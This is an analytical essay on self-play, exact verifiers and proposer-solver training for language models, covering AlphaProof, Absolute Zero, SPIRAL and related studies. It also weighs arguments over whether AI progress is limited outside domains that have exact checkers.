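If two copies of a language model discuss a mathematics problem and agree on an answer, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right, because both copies tend to make the same mistakes. Copies of a chess program share mistakes too, but the rules of chess still determine who wins. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) also reports that long conversations between models tend to drift into similar states, whatever topic they began with.

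Some methods have the model answer the same question many times and reward the most common answer. If a model calculates 17 × 24 ten times and gets 398 six times, training makes 398 more likely, although the right answer is 408.

A verifier is a program that determines exactly whether an output is correct. For a sum, a calculator is enough. For computer code, the verifier can run the code and compare the result with the correct one, and for a formal proof it can check every step. A verifier gives a language model exact feedback, as the rules of chess do for a chess program, but it doesn't supply challenges of the right difficulty. In chess, the learner gets those by playing a copy of itself, while a language model has to get them from somewhere else.

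### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof. The program writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof begins with assumptions and a goal. Each step is a tactic, a short command that might simplify an equation or split the goal into parts. Lean rejects invalid steps and checks the finished proof.

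| | AlphaZero in chess | AlphaProof in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Pieces on the board | Assumptions and remaining goals |
| Move | Legal chess move | Tactic |
| Win | Checkmate | Complete proof that Lean accepts |
| Reward | +1, 0 or −1 at the end | −1 for each tactic |
| Start | The same position every time | One of about 80 million problems |
| Opponent | Copy of itself | None |

AlphaProof loses a point for each tactic it uses, so the value of a position is minus the number of tactics still needed. If a goal splits into parts that need three and five more tactics, only the longer part counts, so the value is −5. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

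A network suggests tactics and estimates values, and a search like AlphaZero's uses both to look ahead. The possible tactics can't all be listed, so the search samples a few from the network and samples more where a line looks promising. When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, the search prioritizes the one that seems hardest, since the proof needs all of them. Because no opponent is waiting for a move, a single search can continue until it finds a proof or reaches its compute limit.

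Before AlphaProof began practising on problems, its network learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, then imitated 300,000 steps from human proofs. To supply the practice problems, the team used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean, usually in several ways. A mistranslated problem was still useful because it was a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. Training favoured problems that AlphaProof solved on only some attempts, which kept the difficulty close to its ability, much as an equal opponent does in a game.

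Hubert and colleagues call this reinforcement learning inspired by AlphaZero. It is not self-play in the strict sense, because there is no second player.

### Practising on variants of one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again after receiving the question. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trains on these together with the original problem. The table shows the share of problems it solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads, excluding geometry, and from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. A TPU day is one day of computing on one of Google's chips.

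| Method | Average computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arrangements.

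The main training took about 80,000 TPU days and translating the problems took another 100,000, a total of nearly 500 years on one chip.

Lean can check a proof, but not whether the formal statement matches the problem someone had in mind. The translation system correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems on its first try. For the 2024 competition, experts therefore translated the problems by hand.

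### A model that writes its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own practice problems. The same model acts as a proposer, which sets programming tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. Training improves it in both roles.

Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double every number in a list and add up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

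- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds an input that works. Here [6] would be as good as [1, 2, 3].
- Given examples of inputs and outputs and a short description, it writes a program, which must also work on examples it has not seen.

The computer runs each proposed program before the solver sees the task. It discards programs that crash, use certain risky functions or give different outputs when run twice. Running the code also gives the correct answer, so the model doesn't have to grade its own answers.

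The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To score the proposer, the system has the solver attempt the task several times. If s is the share of successful attempts, the proposer's reward is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A task that the solver gets right four times in eight attempts earns 0.5, and one it gets right only once earns 0.875. A task it always or never solves earns nothing, and a badly formed task incurs a penalty. The formula therefore gives the most to tasks the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

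They applied the method to a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights that had already been trained on a lot of code. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although the self-play used only coding tasks. Its combined score was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. Several models trained on human mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics, the best averaging 45.8%.

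Larger models gained more. The combined score rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since all these models had already learned from human text and code.

### When the problems stop teaching

In Absolute Zero, the smallest model's scores on tasks like those it practised seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger models kept improving. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes fast early gains followed by collapse in other proposer-solver systems, as the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks.

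Repetition can be hard to detect, because a question about apples and a question about trains may need the same calculation. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that tasks can look varied while repeating the same skills, and that a proposer may return to old types of task in later rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that proposers stagnated early and that standard measures of variety missed it. It suggests that this happens because a proposer writing in ordinary language has no rules like a game's to limit what it can do, so it can earn its reward without understanding why a question is hard.

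The rules of a board game both exclude invalid moves and score the result. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) examined these two functions separately. In its experiments, strict filtering of the proposed tasks kept training stable with every reward tested, including one that only measured whether the solver's answers agreed with each other. Without the filter, none of the rewards prevented collapse. When the solver was rewarded for self-agreement, giving the proposer access to true answers made collapse faster. A verifier that only checks answers may therefore not be enough, and Absolute Zero's checks on the tasks themselves probably matter a great deal.

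Another remedy, used in *SPICE* (2025), is to have the model base its questions on existing documents. This provides a steady supply of new subjects but makes the method more dependent on human data.

### Does playing games improve mathematics?

A game provides an opponent and a clear result, so a language model can use ordinary self-play. It is an open question whether what the model learns is useful for anything else. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three simple zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, and a trading game in which each player values the goods differently. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and was rewarded only for the final result.

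One side may have an advantage, so training subtracts the running average for that game and side from each result. If the player who moves first averages +0.3, a win (+1) counts as +0.7 and a loss (−1) as −1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results. As a control, they trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

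| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 32.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 37.1% | 44.8% | 48.5% |
| Octothinker, 8 billion | 25.6% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | 18.6% | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | 63.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% |

Self-play did best in every row, but the large gains came in the first three models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Some of their improvement may have come from learning to work through a question and give a clear answer, which the other two could already do.

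Liu and colleagues also trained the model against fixed opponents instead of a copy of itself. Training against random moves made the model worse. Against a version of Gemini, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play, where the win rate stayed close to 50%. This fits the idea that games against an equal opponent remain useful for training. The gains still levelled off with longer training.

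Later work makes the result look less certain. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran SPIRAL's published code on the smaller Qwen3 model. On AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, the trained model scored 45% and the untrained model 50%, a difference of only two problems. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same set. On Minerva Math, another test, training raised the score by 18 points.

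Feng and colleagues argue that you cannot tell from a win which reasoning will transfer. "King beats queen" and a calculation of expected winnings may lead to the same bet, but only the calculation is useful in mathematics. They had GPT-4 score how general the reasoning was and adjusted the reward accordingly, which raised the AMC result to 60%. This makes the reward depend on an inexact judge again, although other models and human reviewers broadly agreed with GPT-4's scores.

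Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, compared games with other training material. They first had models imitate a larger model's reasoning, either while it played games or while it solved ordinary problems in logic and mathematics, and then added self-play. For the smaller Qwen3, the average over 13 tests changed as follows:

| Material | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
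| SPIRAL's three games | 45.5% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary problems | 45.5% | 60.8% | Not applicable |
| 29 types of game | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |

SPIRAL's games were thus about as useful as ordinary problems, and most of the gain came from imitation. On another model, Mistral-Nemo, the games gave no benefit, while ordinary problems raised the average by more than 10 points. The experiment does not directly repeat SPIRAL, because the models had less left to learn when self-play began.

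With the amount of imitation data fixed, increasing the number of game types from 4 to 23 did raise the average from 59.1% to 63.5%. A language model wrote 26 of the 29 types. To check each one, Li and colleagues had a different model implement the same rules independently, and rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results.

### Was Karpathy right?

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that language models had no equivalent of self-play, though he expected one to appear. He suggested that one model could create problems for another to solve. Absolute Zero and SPIRAL had already been out for months, so his claim that no equivalent existed was not literally true.

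The claim holds up better as a comparison with AlphaZero, which owed all its skill to self-play, whereas in Li and colleagues' 2026 experiments self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points to small models that had already learned much from human text. Proposer-solver training is close to what Karpathy suggested, but the 2026 papers are mostly about how to keep it from stalling.

### The Riemann hypothesis

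Exact checking has taken language models much further than these experiments suggest. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). Just over two years earlier, AlphaProof had taken days to solve a school olympiad problem.

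*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every five seconds, day and night, would take 2.7 years. Lean's community certified the proof on November 21, after several independent checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) describes computer checks that also confirmed it. A mathematician who wants to rely on the result has to trust Lean and confirm that the formal statement is the right one, but does not have to read the proof.

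This is evidence for the power of exact checking, not for self-play. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The problem was also already stated precisely, and mathematicians had long agreed that it was important. Hubert and colleagues point out that research mathematics also involves inventing new concepts and judging which questions are interesting, and Lean provides no score for either.

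## Do the limits of self-play predict slow progress outside closed rule systems?

Lean can check a mathematical proof, but no program can check whether a lawyer's complaint will win or a new treatment will help. Several writers expect AI to change such work slowly for this reason. No single author sets out the whole argument in terms of self-play, but their writings and the history of game-playing programs suggest four premises:

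1. Superhuman play came from exact, cheap feedback.
2. Where a game or task lacked one of the properties of a board game, developers had to supply something else, such as human data, special algorithms, more computation or real trials.
3. Most consequential work lacks several of these properties at once.
4. The substitutes do not scale as self-play did, because people have to produce the data and real trials take real time.

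If all four are true, progress in this work can go no faster than the real world returns results.

### The case for a speed limit

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow progress in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects on the economy to take decades. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan adds that AI has finished learning from the internet and now "needs to learn by doing". His example is the self-driving car. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, in the publication Transformer, explains that the car's developers followed a loop of practice and improvement much like AlphaZero's, but that it took decades instead of hours because safety limited each round.

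Narayanan stated the claim most directly in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 exchange with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He accepts that a program can learn to handle unusual cases without hand-written code, but thinks much of this learning has to happen in real organisations doing real tasks. He also thinks the consequences of errors matter, because a shopping agent that makes a mistake spends someone's money, whereas a research tool that writes a poor report wastes a reader's time.

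The limits of self-play don't mean that AI will stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. A high test score can therefore count against the claim about learning, but not the claim about adoption.

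Timothy Lee, a journalist, argued in 2023 that chess misleads people about AI (*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*). More computing power always makes a chess program stronger, he wrote, but in most work knowledge matters at least as much. A company can move its computers from one problem to another, but knowing French literature does not help anyone design a rocket. Lee also thinks that new knowledge comes mainly from trial and error, as when Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of a light bulb. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied to him that a more intelligent designer could choose designs that tolerate uncertainty and so need less testing.

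Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, gives the most detailed recent version of this argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He argues that for most jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took. Training a model on this text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code is the work. Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap, since some of the information does not exist yet. For example, nobody knows whether customers will want a new product until someone offers it to them.

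### The case against it

Cotra's main objection is that practice on easy-to-score tasks may reduce the amount of real experience a program needs. She suggests that after ten million attempts at video games, a program might learn to be a lawyer from 10,000 real examples instead of ten million. If a firm could collect 1,000 cases a month, gathering enough would take ten months instead of 833 years. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how real cases could arrive slowly and still hardly delay progress.

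Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, gives a similar reason for optimism in Transformer's article. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so a learner far more efficient than today's self-driving cars is clearly possible. An AI that could quickly learn law, games and drug discovery in digital form would probably have a good general way of learning, and might then need only a little real data in each new field. Reed replies that building such a learner is itself research, which depends on skills nobody has written down. Even if every employee of a chip factory wore a camera, he thinks, it would take months to gather enough recordings and longer to learn how to use them.

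Other critics point to the history of computer chess. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) describes how David Levy, an international master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue six games to none. Kasparov won that match only 4–2 and lost the rematch in 1997. Kasparov then promoted teams of one person and one computer, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything. The essay predicts that claims about the lasting value of people working with AI will fail in the same way.

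This history is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what machines will never do. It is weaker evidence about how fast they will improve, because chess has exact rules and machines still needed almost two decades after Levy won his bet to beat the world champion. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that people add little to a chess program, and attribute this to the computer's speed. The essay's better counterexample is predicting the shapes of proteins. By the essay's figures, accuracy had stuck at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The computer's speed alone cannot explain that improvement, but AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it also shows how much a program may depend on slow experiments people have already done.

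### Learning from the world instead of a simulator

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton write that game-playing agents did not progress from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. They say language models then gained breadth by learning from human text, but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. They expect a new generation of agents to have both breadth and the ability to discover, by learning continuously from the results of their actions.

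These agents would use what Silver and Sutton call grounded rewards, which are measurements of the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. Suppose a user wants to get fitter. In a simple version, the reward might be

reward = a × hours of sleep + b × steps walked − c × resting heart rate

The agent tries different advice and learns which advice raises this number. Meanwhile, a second process adjusts a, b and c according to how satisfied the user is, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

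This gives the agent something to learn from in tasks without a winner, but the reward is less exact than checkmate. A drug that slows the heart would improve the score without making the user fitter. The user's complaints could correct the formula afterwards, though Silver and Sutton admit no guarantee of getting it right. The results also arrive no sooner, since a resting heart rate takes weeks to change. Silver and Sutton accept this delay too, and note that drug trials cannot finish overnight, which may act as "a natural brake" on how fast AI can improve itself.

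Silver left DeepMind and started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the six people it named as cofounders that September had worked on AlphaStar. The company had no product when it chose Google to supply its computing in June, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investors evidently take the idea seriously, but there are no results yet to test it.

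Sutton has cofounded a different company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from the world itself. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton's view of simulation is closer to Reed's than to Cotra's, although he is far more hopeful than Reed about what agents can learn from real experience.

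### What the games support

The history of self-play supports the premise that exact, easily computed feedback made superhuman play possible, but feedback was not enough by itself. Go programs in the 1990s still played badly, although their games had the same rules as AlphaZero's and outcomes just as clear.

When a game lacked a property that self-play had relied on, developers had to supply something extra, but in some games that help has become much cheaper or unnecessary. Training Ataraxos to play Stratego cost thousands of dollars, compared with millions for DeepNash, and the latest Generals.io program needed no human games. Lee described chess as a game with no hidden information and no chance, but self-play no longer requires either feature. One reader of his essay made the same objection, citing AlphaStar.

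These savings came from better algorithms and faster simulators, and each program still practised on the exact rules of its game. The games therefore show that problems with hidden information and long-delayed rewards can become practical to solve, but not that a program can do without a simulator or learn what people want by playing copies of itself.

### Work without a scoreboard

The table compares two closed tasks with three kinds of ordinary work. The entries are rough judgements.

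| Task | Exact, fast simulator | Who or what decides the result | Wait for the result | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | The rules | Seconds | None |
| Formal proof | Yes | Lean | Seconds to hours | None |
| Freelance design | No | The client | Days | Rejected work |
| Treating a chronic illness | No | The patient's health | Months or years | Harm to the patient |
| Running a company | No | Profit, which depends on rivals | Years | Lost money and jobs |

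Running a company has a further difficulty, which Narayanan raised with Cotra. Success depends on having an advantage over competitors, who can use the same AI. A program that had mastered the job would therefore face copies of itself, as in self-play, but it would have no game to practise in first.

Most consequential work does seem to lack several of these properties, but mathematics and much of programming are important exceptions. They have exact checkers, and AI companies depend heavily on both fields. Even programming is only partly checkable, though. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. A repair can pass the tests and still be badly written or hard to maintain.

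Waiting for results limits learning in a different way from a shortage of data. If each round of learning depends on the one before, then

total time = number of rounds × wait for each result

AlphaZero's chess network went through 700,000 training steps in nine hours. If a treatment takes three months to show an effect, researchers get four rounds of feedback a year. Treating a million patients instead of a thousand makes each result more precise, but does not add a fifth round. The only ways to go faster are to find an earlier sign of success or to need fewer rounds. Cotra, Davidson and Bostrom all expect fewer rounds to be enough.

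### How well the substitutes scaled by late 2026

In the 2025 exchange, Narayanan said that significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his thesis. There is little sign of such generalisation. SPIRAL's self-play improved some language models at mathematics, but the gains were uneven, and later experiments made them look smaller. The evidence on simulation is mixed. Racing drones needed little real flight data after training in a simulator, whereas self-driving cars needed long experience on real roads.

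Progress on ordinary computer work has been much faster than the argument would suggest. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

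That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months on work that has no exact checker. It is strong evidence against the idea that AI can improve quickly only where a program can score the answer. The agents still failed on nearly three in five projects, and Narayanan considers this kind of task easier because a client can reject a bad design before it does harm.

Medicine provides a test of simulation. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases where both had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

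A simulated patient was evidently realistic enough to reveal a large difference in diagnostic skill. But this kind of simulation is possible only because doctors have already diagnosed a similar patient and recorded what they found. It also tests only diagnosis, so learning whether a new drug helps still requires giving it to people and waiting for the results.

Narayanan also told Cotra that it would be "a big shift" if a general-purpose assistant that could send emails and book flights worked well enough in 2025 or 2026 that people wanted to use it. OpenAI's Dots can now browse the web, send email and make purchases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).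 People clearly want such assistants, but sign-ups don't measure how often the agents get things wrong, and reliability was Narayanan's main doubt.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because forecasting does not reward huge amounts of computation as chess does. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best programs. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points in spring 2025. The prediction has held so far, but another gain of that size by the programs would refute it.

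### Human text as stored experience

Unlike AlphaZero, which began with only the rules, the models behind these results began with a vast amount of human text, so their success does not show that self-play can work without a simulator.

Text can partly replace real-world feedback because much of it records feedback that people have already received. A medical textbook contains the results of trials that took decades, and a model trained on it can use those results without repeating the trials. This is why the limits of self-play turned out to be a poor guide to how fast AI would improve at work that people have described well. It also suggests that the limits might return for questions that nobody has answered yet.

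Lee made a similar point with the example of a physics student who reaches the edge of current knowledge after 20 textbooks and would not get much further by reading another 180. He expected AI to level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason. The medical result does not settle whether he was right, because MAI-DxO did far better than individual physicians, but on cases that medicine as a whole had already solved. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude went beyond what anyone knew, but in a field where a computer can check every step, as Lean did for this proof.

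It is also hard to tell how much of the recent progress came from transfer. A model that does well on freelance projects may have learned general skills from code and games, or its developers may have trained it on thousands of similar projects. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. Some of this pays for practice environments, which experts in each subject have to help design. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds them, warns that working too fast will "just produce slop". If most of the gains came from such environments, developers would have to repeat this work for each new kind of job, as Reed expects, but if they came mainly from transfer, Cotra is right that the next job will need much less work.

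### What each side can still claim

People who expect slow progress outside closed rule systems can still argue that no one has reached superhuman skill through self-play alone in work without an exact simulator. Silver and Sutton accept their further point that new drugs need trials and new products need customers. Narayanan and Kapoor's separate claim that adoption is slow has held up better than the claim about learning. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, even though models improved greatly over the year.

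Critics of the argument can say that it treated the limits of one training method as limits on AI in general. It gave little reason to expect a sixteenfold improvement on freelance work in about a year. The remaining constraint is also narrower than the argument implied. It applies most strongly where results take months to arrive and no existing record can substitute for them, and it weakens as models learn more from each trial.

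The main disagreement is about how much real experience a capable model needs for a job it has never practised. As Cotra pointed out in 2025, outsiders cannot measure this without knowing what the model trained on, which AI companies do not publish.
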